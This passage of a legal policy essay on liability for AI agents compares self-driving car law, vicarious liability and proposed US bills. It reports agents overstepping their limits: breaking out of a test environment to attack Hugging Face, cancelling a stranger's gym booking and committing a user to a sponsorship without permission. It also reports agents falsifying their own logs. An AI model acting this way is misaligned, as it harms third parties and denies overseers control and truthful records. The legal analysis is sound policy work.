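The best statistics come from America, where research by the robotaxi company Waymo, cited by the department, found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that San Francisco's former transport director told the committee he questioned operators' safety claims, and that its members doubted results from American cities would carry over to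 London's streets. Even if the average figures are right, they can't show whether the car that hit Maya drove well that morning. The traffic infraction rule is better suited to judging that, because it compares a single manoeuvre with what the law requires of a person.

### What is actually in force

Most of this scheme doesn't operate yet.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Insurer pays first | In force since 2021, but only for cars on a government list that has apparently always been empty |
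| Ban on tampering with a vehicle's self-driving software | In force since January 2026 |
| Permits for driverless passenger services | Available since May 2026 |
| Authorisation, responsible companies and penalties | Not yet in force |
| Immunity for the user-in-charge | Not yet in force |

The government can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved the safety principles. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the transport minister, Lightwood (2026), promised to submit them in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary documents, reports that the government expects the full framework by late 2027.

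In the meantime, responsibility remains with a human. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London in autonomous cars on 3 September 2026. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the companies licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so a driver sits ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the whole journey. At that time, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the new permit process.

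### Germany's keeper and technical supervisor

Germany had less to change, because its traffic law never placed liability on the driver alone. Under the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*), the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, is strictly liable if its operation kills or injures someone or damages property. The main exception is force majeure. Keepers must have insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. If Maya had been cycling in Berlin, her claim would have been much the same whether a person or a computer was driving.

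Legislators permitted level 3 driving in 2017 and level 4 driving in approved operating areas in 2021. They doubled the limits on the keeper's strict liability when the car was driving itself, to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property. A driverless car must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch it off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes, such as crossing a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car continuously. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor's mistakes.

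German law therefore moved responsibility away from the driver but left it with the owner. A family that never touches the controls is still liable for harm its car causes, though in practice the insurer pays and can then claim against the manufacturer. The nearest equivalent for AI agents would be to make Andrew liable as the keeper of his agent, however careful he had been. That seems harsh on a private individual unless he is insured.

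### California's notices to manufacturers

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo robotaxi after it made an illegal U-turn. They couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. This gap in the law had existed for more than seven years, since California began allowing driverless testing in April 2018.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, announced new rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can send its manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The department then investigates, and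 The Washington Times (2026) reports that the department may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a manufacturer that can't fix the problem.

Wheelfront, a motoring website, complains that the notices carry no fine. But a fine of a few hundred dollars, which makes a human driver more careful, would not deter Waymo, whereas losing its permit would end its business in the state. A notice also reaches the only party that can correct the same mistake in every car. However, the system depends on the department's willingness to use its powers against a popular service.

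The notices do not compensate people who have been hurt. Manufacturers must show that they can cover $5 million in claims, but the victim still has to win under ordinary tort law. California has no equivalent of the British rule that the insurer pays first.

### When a human was supposed to be watching

Two American deaths show what happens when the car does most of the driving but a human is still expected to supervise it.

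On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed her. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking system. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down. Prosecutors said she was streaming a television show on her phone, which her lawyers disputed.

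Federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. They also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its safety drivers badly, and doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to machines that usually work. A county prosecutor had already found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death.

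The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone", because she takes the blame for a system she had little control over. The new British act wouldn't have given Vasquez immunity, because a car with a safety driver monitoring it isn't travelling "autonomously" as the act defines the word. A company that wants to avoid responsibility could therefore keep a person in the seat. Developers of AI agents could do the same by asking the user to approve each action. If Andrew had clicked "approve" 200 times in an evening, he would have been no more attentive than Vasquez by the end, but he would be on record as having agreed to everything.

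*Benavides v. Tesla* had a different result. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. According to the electric vehicle news site Electrek, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

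Their lawyers argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and had let people use it on roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee, who had settled separately, and 33% on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

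In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing the company makes no sense when the jury mainly blamed the driver. iFeng (2026), a Chinese news site, reports that three state attorneys general want the appeals court to reverse the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's own share of the compensation, the $200 million in punitive damages would fall to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending.

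Florida's method of dividing fault suits shared control better than an all-or-nothing choice between driver and manufacturer. But the families waited more than six years for a verdict, and they still don't know how much of it will stand. Under the German rule, an insurer would have owed them compensation straight away, up to the legal limit, and could have argued with Tesla afterwards about how to divide the fault.

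### Could the same scheme cover a software agent?

The British and German schemes share six features: a defined operating area, authorisation in advance, a responsible party that the authorities can identify before anything goes wrong, recorded data, compulsory insurance and human driving as the standard of comparison. These features depend on one another. Excusing the user is fair because an official has confirmed that the car doesn't need watching, and officials can confirm this only because they know where the car will drive. A general-purpose agent such as Andrew's has none of these features by default.

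#### The operating area

A robotaxi in Phoenix can't get into a hospital's records, but an agent with a web browser can reach almost any public website, and nobody could list in advance all the circumstances it will meet.

An agent's permissions are the closest substitute for a car's map. A hospital's scheduling agent that can open only one calendar is rather like a shuttle bus on a fixed route, and regulators could assess it in much the same way. For Andrew's agent, a useful boundary would depend on the action rather than the website. For example, the agent might be allowed to read anything but change only its user's own bookings. Unlike a car, which doesn't change its own map, a capable agent may find a way round its boundary. OpenAI's agents broke out of the environment that was supposed to contain them.

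#### Approval before use

An examiner can test a car against ten principles because driving is a single job. A general-purpose agent does thousands of jobs, and a user can add another by installing a tool. Its developer may also replace the underlying model every few months.

However, the British act authorises individual features of a vehicle, so a car might be allowed to drive itself on motorways but not in towns. A legislature could treat agents the same way and authorise, for example, a booking feature that asks the user before doing anything that affects other people. Users would be immune while they stayed within that feature, but would remain responsible if they gave the same agent unrestricted access to a browser. Developers would then have a commercial reason to seek approval, since customers would presumably prefer a product that protects them from liability.

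Authorisation would not have covered OpenAI's agents when they attacked Hugging Face, because they were still being tested. Herzberg's death also happened during a test. Rules for finished products would not cover either case, so a scheme for agents would need separate conditions for testing.

#### A responsible company

The easiest feature to copy for AI agents would be the single responsible company. A self-driving car contains sensors, maps and software from many suppliers, much as Andrew's agent combined a model from Anthropic with a program from OpenClaw. Under the British act, one company answers to the regulator for the whole vehicle and can recover its costs from the suppliers through its contracts, so nobody has to work out in advance which supplier will be at fault. If each agent had to identify its responsible company to every website it used, Hugging Face wouldn't have had to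 wait for OpenAI to come forward.

The obvious gap is free software. A volunteer project may have no financially sound company to answer for its agent, and no volunteer would want to take on that responsibility. A legislature could ban agents that nobody answers for, but the ban would be very hard to enforce against a program that anyone can download. It could instead make whoever runs such an agent responsible for it, as Germany does with a car's keeper. That would at least give people a reason to check whether a company answers for an agent before they use it.

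#### Records

Good records help a victim only if the victim can get them. In *Benavides*, Tesla said it didn't have key data from the crash, and an expert working for the families then recovered it from the car's computer. The British act lets the government require companies to collect data and share it with insurers. It also provides for inspectors who can demand evidence to find the cause of an incident, without assigning blame. METR, by contrast, could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave it access.

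Agents already produce far more detailed logs than cars do, but the logs are less trustworthy. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own logs, which a car can't do with its data recorder. A separate system that the agent can't alter would therefore have to keep the record. The logs would also contain the user's private emails and documents, so an insurer shouldn't see the full logs after every complaint.

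#### Insurance

Since 1930, Britain has required motorists to insure against injuring other people. Insurers know how often cars crash and roughly what a broken leg costs, so they can set premiums. They have little comparable experience with AI agents. An agent that makes the same mistake on a thousand websites in one morning could also produce a thousand claims at once. Self-driving cars that run the same software share this problem to some extent, but each car can only harm people and property near it. Some losses may be too large for any insurer to cover.

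The British insurance rule also covers only death, injury and damage to property. If Parliament extended it unchanged to AI agents, the insurer would pay when a hospital's agent caused a patient's death, but it would owe nothing to the stranger at the gym, or to Hugging Face for the cost of its investigation. A version for agents would have to cover some purely financial losses, perhaps with a cap on each claim to keep premiums affordable.

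#### A careful and competent assistant

Most adults know what good driving looks like, and Britain has an official Highway Code and a driving test. People have a similar but vaguer understanding of good work in an ordinary office. A careful and competent assistant asked to book a gym class wouldn't cancel a stranger's place to see whether it was possible. We can tell that Andrew's agent fell below that standard without examining the model.

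An AI system can be compared with a careful and competent person only when people do the same job. No one person does what 700 hackers working together through a message board do, so a regulator would have to write a standard for that from scratch.

The British rule about the imaginary driver's state of mind would also cause problems if applied to AI agents. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic hacking offence only if they know that the access is unauthorised. If officials had to assume that nothing could be proved about what an imaginary hacker knew, no agent could commit the equivalent of hacking. A traffic code for agents would need new rules based only on what the agent did, such as a ban on changing another person's records without their permission.

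## Should a company answer for an AI agent as an employer answers for an employee?

Suppose Andrew had hired a concierge company to get him into the gym class, and one of its employees had removed the stranger from the waiting list. Under the existing rule of vicarious liability, the company would be responsible for what she did even if it had chosen her well, supervised her and told her never to touch other people's bookings.

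### What an employer pays for

Vicarious liability combines strict liability with fault. The employer is liable no matter how careful it was, but only if the employee did something wrong. If a company's driver is obeying every rule when a child runs out in front of the van and is hit, the driver has committed no tort and the company owes nothing. By contrast, strict liability for blasting applies even if the crew made no mistake.

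The employee must also have been acting within the scope of the job, but an employer can't escape liability just by forbidding the conduct. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver obstructed a competitor's bus and damaged it, despite the company's written orders not to obstruct rival buses. The company had to pay because he had been trying to win passengers for it. An AI agent that breaks a gym's rules to get its user a place is much like that driver.

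An employer is generally not liable for harm an employee causes while pursuing their own ends. In *Joel v. Morison* (1834), an English judge said that a master is not liable for a servant who goes off "on a frolic of his own". The employer remains liable during a small deviation, or "detour", such as a driver's stop for lunch on the way to a delivery. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v. Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a supermarket was not vicariously liable for an auditor who had published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a vendetta rather than the supermarket's business.

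An American court took a broader view in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968). A drunk sailor, returning at night to a Coast Guard ship in a dry dock, turned wheels on the dock wall that let water into the dock's tanks. The ship slid over and part of the dock sank. The sailor wasn't serving the Coast Guard in any way, but the government had to pay. Judge Henry Friendly reasoned that an enterprise is responsible for accidents characteristic of its activities, and that damage done by a drunk sailor returning to his ship was such an accident.

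The broader view suits AI agents much better. If lawmakers copied the rule on frolics literally, a company would pay when its agent bent the rules to finish a task, but not when the agent dropped the task and pursued a goal nobody had given it, which is the more alarming failure. Under Friendly's reasoning, the company would pay in both cases, because strange deviations are a characteristic risk of running AI agents.

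### Why a contractor is different

A business is usually not liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor. If a restaurant hires a plumber who floods the flat below, the neighbour claims against the plumber. Whether a worker counts as an employee or a contractor depends mainly on who controls how the work is done. A restaurant tells its waiters how to serve, but it tells a plumber only what needs fixing. A business can still be liable for a contractor in some cases, such as when it chose the contractor carelessly or the work is unusually dangerous.

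By this test an agent looks more like the plumber than the waiter, since Andrew said what he wanted and the agent chose the method. But the contractor rule is tolerable only because the neighbour can sue the plumber, who probably has insurance. Nobody can sue an agent, so treating it as a contractor would leave the stranger with no claim unless another company took the contractor's place.

### No wrongdoer to answer for

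An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, despite the name. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) comments that a computer program cannot be one, and calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". An employer answers for an employee only when the employee has committed a tort. Software cannot commit a tort because it is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty of care.

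Courts have overcome a smaller version of this problem. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Company* (1928), a woman could not sue her husband for carelessly injuring her, because the law then barred claims between spouses. New York's highest court let her sue his employer instead. A judge could extend that reasoning to software, but it would be a long step, because the husband owed his wife a duty that the law only prevented her from enforcing, whereas an AI agent owes no duty at all. The change will therefore probably have to come from a legislature.

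Until then, a business can reduce its liability by replacing people with software. If a hospital's human scheduler carelessly moves a heart patient down the list and the patient dies, the hospital must pay the family, even if it was well managed. If an AI agent makes the same mistake, the family has to prove that the hospital or the developer was careless, or that the agent was defective.

### Treating the conduct as if a human had done it

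The usual solution is a legal fiction in which a court asks whether the agent's conduct would have been a tort if a human had done it. If so, the developer or deployer has to pay, even if it was careful. The agent gains no rights and doesn't become a legal person.

The comparison with a human is needed because much harm is lawful. If Andrew's agent had taken the last place by refreshing the booking page faster than everyone else, the stranger would have lost out, but a person who did the same would have wronged nobody. Cancelling someone else's place, by contrast, would be a wrong if a person did it. A rule that made developers liable for every unwanted effect on a third party would treat both cases alike.

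In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Anat Lior compares the person or company behind an AI system to an employer. She uses this comparison to justify holding that person or company strictly liable, without making the system a legal person.

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address a different problem, which is that many legal rules depend on intent and AI programs, in their view, have none. They want the law to apply objective standards, such as reasonable care, or to presume intentions from behaviour, and to hold the people and companies behind the program responsible on that basis. A company should not owe a lower duty of care because it replaced a person with a program. This principle is the best argument for the repair, because it would close the gap in the hospital case without requiring the hospital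 to do more than it already does for its staff.

Herbosch argues that courts should look for a defect in the AI agent rather than treat it like an employee, because today's agents resemble traditional products more than people commonly assume. This approach works where a claimant can show what was wrong with the design. It helps much less when the only clear evidence is that the agent did something for which a person would have been liable.

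### Where a human standard misfits

Legal standards for human conduct assume human abilities. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* lists things that AI agents may soon be able to do but people cannot, such as copying themselves, erasing their own memories and dealing with hundreds of people at once. Judges and jurors would have to decide whether an act that no human could perform would have been unlawful if a human had performed it.

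Suppose an agent makes 1,000 copies of itself, and each copy requests one appointment through a small clinic's website. The site crashes and patients can't reach the clinic. A thousand people who each sent one request would have done nothing wrong, but one person who sent a thousand at once might have been careless. The fiction doesn't settle which comparison is right. The institute's alternative, placing legal duties on agents themselves, would let lawmakers write a rule for this situation.

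A human standard can also be too low. An agent that reads medical scans might find tumours that no radiologist could see if its developer let it spend another minute on each scan. If the developer doesn't allow the extra minute and the agent misses such a tumour, the developer can argue that a competent radiologist would have missed it too.

In other cases the standard is arguably too high. Suppose a hospital's human schedulers wrongly delay 30 urgent patients a year, and each delay costs the patient $200,000 on average. Six of the delays are careless, and the rest are mistakes a competent person could make. An AI agent causes only ten such delays a year, but all ten are blunders no competent scheduler would make, such as reading a date backwards.

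| | Human schedulers | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful delays in a year | 30 | 10 |
| Total harm | $6 million | $2 million |
| Delays that count as careless by human standards | 6 | 10 |
| Compensation owed | $1.2 million | $2 million |
| Loss left with patients | $4.8 million | $0 |

The agent causes a third as much harm as the humans but attracts more liability, so a hospital that looked only at its legal costs would keep the humans. A court could instead compare overall error rates, but then the agent would pass easily and the ten patients it harmed would get nothing, even though an obvious blunder harmed each of them. Ramakrishnan calls the choice of comparison the "baseline problem". Judging each act separately seems better for the victims, and it distorts the hospital's incentives less than it appears to, since using the agent also saves the hospital the cost of treating the 20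 additional patients the humans would have harmed.

### Rhode Island's bill

Legislators in Rhode Island wrote the human comparison into a bill in 2025. Its Senate sponsor, Victoria Gu, described the target as a system that "does something harmful that the user never intended", as What's Up Newp (2025), a local news site, reported. Senate bill 358 had a companion in the House, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025). Under the House text, a developer would be strictly liable if:

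- its model did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" had done it
- that conduct was the factual and proximate cause of an injury to someone who was not a user of the model
- neither the user, nor any business that had modified the model or built software around it, intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it

The bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train, along with their copies and certain modified versions. It excluded defamation and applied only to kinds of injury that would support an ordinary negligence claim.

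Many torts and most crimes depend on a state of mind. California's SB 53 does not specify what an imaginary human offender was thinking, and British law on self-driving cars assumes that nothing can be proved about the offender's thoughts. Rhode Island's drafters instead had the court presume that an AI system had the required state of mind if a person who did the same things in similar circumstances would have had it. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, but not by arguing that software has no mind. Somebody who uses stolen credentials to enter a company's servers knows that she has no permission, so a court would presume that OpenAI's agents knew they had none when they entered Hugging Face's servers.

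The developer would have two defences. It could prove that the model met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. It could also prove a "capabilities failure", meaning that the model performed worse than the user expected but did nothing that would be wrongful in a human, as with the missed tumour. Both defences largely repeat the comparison with a human on which the claimant must already have succeeded, so they would probably decide few cases.

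#### The clause on anticipation

The condition about what others could have anticipated is the weakest part of the bill. The Rhode Island General Assembly's summary says that a developer would not be liable if the user's intentional or negligent behaviour caused the harm. But the bill's text excuses the developer whenever the user could reasonably have anticipated the AI's conduct, even if the user took every sensible precaution, in which case neither of them has to pay.

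The exemption would also widen as misbehaviour by AI agents became better known. After the incidents of summer 2026 and the warnings from agencies such as ASD, a developer could argue that any user should anticipate that an agent may exploit a flaw in a website. It could strengthen that argument by adding a page of warnings to its terms of use. Strict liability would then cover only new kinds of misbehaviour, although the familiar kinds are the ones developers are best placed to fix.

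Another difficulty arises in the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI was both the developer and the user. Stronger evidence that OpenAI should have anticipated the attack would weaken the strict liability claim under the 2025 bill. Hugging Face could still use that evidence in a negligence claim, because the bill would leave existing remedies in place.

The bill never reached a vote. The Senate committee recommended on 18 March 2025 that it be held for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358*, and BillTrack50's *RI S0358* lists it as dead from 20 June. A New York bill, *A. 8833*, uses nearly identical wording on strict liability to non-users.

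### The 2026 version

Representative Lauren Carson and three colleagues tried again in February 2026 with a bill of the same name, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), which went to the House Judiciary Committee. They fixed the clause on anticipation, so that a developer would escape strict liability only if the user or an intermediary intended the conduct or caused it through negligence. The new bill would also let users claim, which resolves an ambiguity in the 2025 text about whether a victim who separately had an account with the same chatbot counted as a "non-user".

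Although the bill is meant to add strict liability, other changes in the 2026 text would take away part of the protection that people already have. The two defences are "absolute" and also defeat claims under the common law and existing statutes. Suppose a developer carelessly leaves out a $20,000 confirmation step that would have prevented an injury, but its agent still performs as well as a competent human. The victim can sue for negligence today, but the developer would have a complete defence under the bill.

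The gym case shows how the two texts work. A lower place in a queue would probably not count as an injury under the 2025 bill, so suppose the class was for rehabilitation and missing it set back the stranger's recovery from a knee operation. Suppose also that Claude is large enough for the bill to cover it, and that the agent's conduct would be a tort or crime if a human had done it, which seems likely because the agent cancelled another person's booking without permission.

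| What happened | Who pays now | 2025 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew wanted the hack | Andrew | Andrew | Andrew |
| Andrew was careless | Andrew | Andrew | Andrew |
| Andrew knew of the risk and took reasonable care | Nobody | Nobody | Anthropic |
| Anthropic was careless and Andrew could not have anticipated the removal | Anthropic, if the stranger can prove it | Anthropic | Anthropic |
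| Everyone took care and nobody could have anticipated the removal | Nobody | Anthropic | Anthropic |

The bills make the most difference in the last row, where the stranger recovers nothing under negligence law. They also help him when Anthropic was careless, because he would not need its test results. But he would probably have to prove that neither Andrew nor the OpenClaw project was at fault, since this is one of the conditions for liability. That would be hard for him, as he has no access to the chat, the settings or the software's development history.

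The stranger is worst off if Andrew was even slightly negligent, because neither bill then gives the stranger a strict liability claim against Anthropic, and Andrew may be unable to pay for a knee injury. The ordinary rules of vicarious liability are better for the stranger. When a company's driver and another motorist are both to blame for a crash, the company is still liable.

### The proposals in Congress

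On 7 October 2026, U.S. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm that their agents cause (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* notes that the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for "catastrophic" risks the same day. Trahan's draft is aimed at injured people more generally, so it is more relevant to the kind of incident that has occurred.

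The SAFE AI Act is mainly a regulatory bill. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November that would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The December discussion draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as the news site Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That would address the main shortcoming of SB 53, which gives victims nothing. But "unintended" is a broad word, and unless the final text defines what makes an action wrongful, courts would have to work out for themselves why an agent may outbid a stranger at an auction but may not cancel his booking.

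A narrower proposal, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make both the operators and the developers of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

| Proposal | What triggers liability | Who would pay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island, 2025 | Conduct that would be a tort or crime in a human, and that the user could not have anticipated | Developers of the largest models | Dead |
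| Rhode Island, 2026 | The same conduct, if the user was not at fault | Developers of any size, including businesses that fine-tune a model | Sent to a House committee in February 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Harm to third parties by a developer's agents | Developers | Draft |
| SAFE AI Act | A model's unintended actions against third parties | Developers | Discussion draft |
| Hawley and Murphy | Hacking by an agent | Operators and developers | Introduced |

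Gabriel Weil, who publicly supported the Rhode Island bill in 2025, called on Congress in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) to make three changes so that AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. His earlier work addresses conduct through the human comparison. For catastrophic risks, he has argued that training frontier models is abnormally dangerous, and that courts should award punitive damages in smaller cases to reflect the disaster a company risked but did not cause. The two aims need separate rules because a company could pay for every hacked waiting list and still pay nothing for a risk that hasn't yet materialised.

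### Who is the employer?

Most of these proposals treat the developer as the employer. In *AI and Liability*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) would give that role to the deployer. He begins with a German court that held Google liable in June 2026 for false statements in its AI search summaries, which the court called "above all an expression of Google's business activities". He compares such a company with one that hires human writers and is responsible for what they write. In a passage reprinted in TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*, he describes AI agents as "agents of the person or organization that deploys them".

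Treating the company as an employer works well for Google, which built the system, ran it and profited from it, but is harsher on a dentist who buys a booking agent. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, raises the question of whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear the risk of errors they could not have foreseen. If only deployers had to pay for harm, developers would at most lose customers when their systems misbehaved. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, considers the gaps in model developers' liability the most important ones remaining.

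Employment law has faced a similar problem with borrowed workers. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v. Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority had hired out a crane and its driver to a firm unloading a ship, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The House of Lords held that the harbour authority was still responsible for the driver, because the firm had told him which cargo to lift but not how to work the crane. A developer that rents out an agent is in much the same position, because the customer chooses the agent's tasks but the developer's training determines how the agent carries them out.

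#### Dividing responsibility by the log

*Acting with AI* sets out a more detailed way to divide responsibility, based on the record of what the user asked for and what the agent did. Its main example is a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent pursued that goal by a method he had not authorised, agreeing on his behalf to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000).

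A court would examine the harmful step itself, using four questions that the log can answer:

1. Did a human give the agent an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals and actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the permissions that the agent had?
4. Was the step irreversible, legally significant, harmful to third parties or outside the user's usual environment, and did the agent take it without asking?

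If the chain is intact, as it was in Davos, the agent resembles an independent contractor. The user is generally not responsible for a method he neither controlled nor approved, and the developer or deployer can be liable for letting the agent take such a step without confirmation. If the agent replaced the user's goal with one of its own, it was on a frolic. The user is then not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. When the user controls every step, the system is only a tool, and the ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply.

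In the gym case, the agent's act followed from Andrew's request. He asked for a better position, the agent looked for ways to improve it, and one way was to remove the person at the front. The agent should have asked first, because removing that person affected a third party and the agent could not undo it. This suggests that Anthropic or the OpenClaw project is to blame. Andrew would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent permission to do anything.

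The framework gives courts something concrete to look for, and it treats missing or doctored logs as evidence against the company that controlled them. But it uses the employment comparison in an unusual way. In ordinary law, the contractor rule and the rule on frolics release the employer and leave the worker liable. The framework uses them to release the user and then brings in the developer under product liability, so the developer's liability is still subject to the weaknesses of product law, including doubt about whether software is a product.

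The control test also favors inattentive users. A user who checks every step becomes responsible for the method, while one who makes a vague request and leaves the agent unsupervised does not. The framework partly corrects this by reducing the claims of users who knowingly switch off confirmations. A legislature could go further by keeping users liable for their own carelessness, as both Rhode Island bills do.

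#### Letting the victim claim from either company

How blame is divided matters a great deal to the companies, but very little to the stranger who was harmed and can't read the log. English law can hold two firms liable for one worker's negligence. In *Viasystems v. Thermal Transfer* (2005), a young fitter's assistant supervised by two firms crawled through some ducting, broke a sprinkler and flooded a factory. The Court of Appeal held both firms vicariously liable and divided the cost equally between them.

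A similar rule for agents would let a patient's family recover the whole loss from the hospital that deployed the scheduler. The hospital could then claim a share from the developer, perhaps most of it if the fault lay in the model. Companies can agree on those shares in advance by contract, and they have the logs and lawyers needed to dispute them. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the administration's preference for liability to produce conflicts over who pays. The rule would keep the victim out of those conflicts, though companies would still have them.

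### Models that anyone can download

The comparison with an employer is weakest when a developer publishes a model's weights. An employer can supervise, retrain and dismiss its workers, but a developer has no such control over a model that others have downloaded. The developer is closer to a driving school, which doesn't pay for crashes that its former pupils cause years later.

The 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made a model's original developer responsible for copies that other people had combined with new software or fine-tuned for up to $1 million. It treated a copy as a new model if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for $5 million seems to fall into neither group, so perhaps nobody would have been strictly liable for it. The 2026 bill has no minimum model size, so it could make a university strictly liable for a small model that a student trained and posted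 online.

Critics worry that such rules would stop developers from publishing weights. The concern is reasonable, because developers who give their models away can't cover the expected cost of claims by raising prices, as companies that charge for access can, and small developers would be the first to stop publishing.

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes that whoever runs a model should be liable for what it does. Anthropic would be liable for Claude even when running it on computers rented from Google, but Google would be liable if it ran Kimi, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. Someone who ran a downloaded model at home would be personally liable. Liability would therefore match control fairly closely. Businesses would also have a reason to prefer models that behave well, which would put some pressure on developers of open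 models to make theirs safer.

However, a person running the model at home may know nothing about its hidden tendencies and have no money to pay for the harm they cause. A developer could also avoid liability for a model it hadn't tested properly by giving it away. A better rule would hold whoever runs the model liable for its conduct, and keep the developer liable for dangerous behaviour that it knew about or would have found with reasonable testing before release. The developer wouldn't have to supervise everyone who runs the model after that.

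## Can anyone, or the system itself, be guilty when no human intended the act?

An employer can owe compensation for an employee's wrong even if the employer did nothing wrong. Criminal courts are much less willing to reason this way, because a conviction condemns the defendant and may lead to prison. For most serious crimes, the prosecution must prove both a prohibited act and mens rea, the mental state that the crime requires. A customer who leaves a restaurant with someone else's umbrella, thinking it is her own, isn't guilty of theft because she didn't intend to take another person's property.

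When an AI agent hacks a website without being asked, the act looks criminal, but only software planned it, and no court can try software. A prosecutor therefore has to prove that a person or company had the mental state the crime requires.

### Who "intentionally" accessed the computer?

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986. Its main offences differ in what the defendant must have intended.

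| Offence | Mental state about the access | Mental state about the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intentional | No damage needed |
| Fraud | Knowing, with intent to defraud | No damage needed |
| Sending harmful code | Knowingly sends the code | Intentional |
| Reckless damage | Intentional | Reckless |
| Causing damage and loss | Intentional | None required |

The offence of reckless damage looks the most promising for a prosecutor. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, argues that it could cover a company that switches off a skilled hacking model's safeguards and tests it with some route to the internet. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the prosecutor must also prove that the defendant intentionally accessed somebody's computer without permission. OpenAI intended to run a test and may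 have been reckless about where it would lead, which is different from intending to enter Hugging Face's servers.

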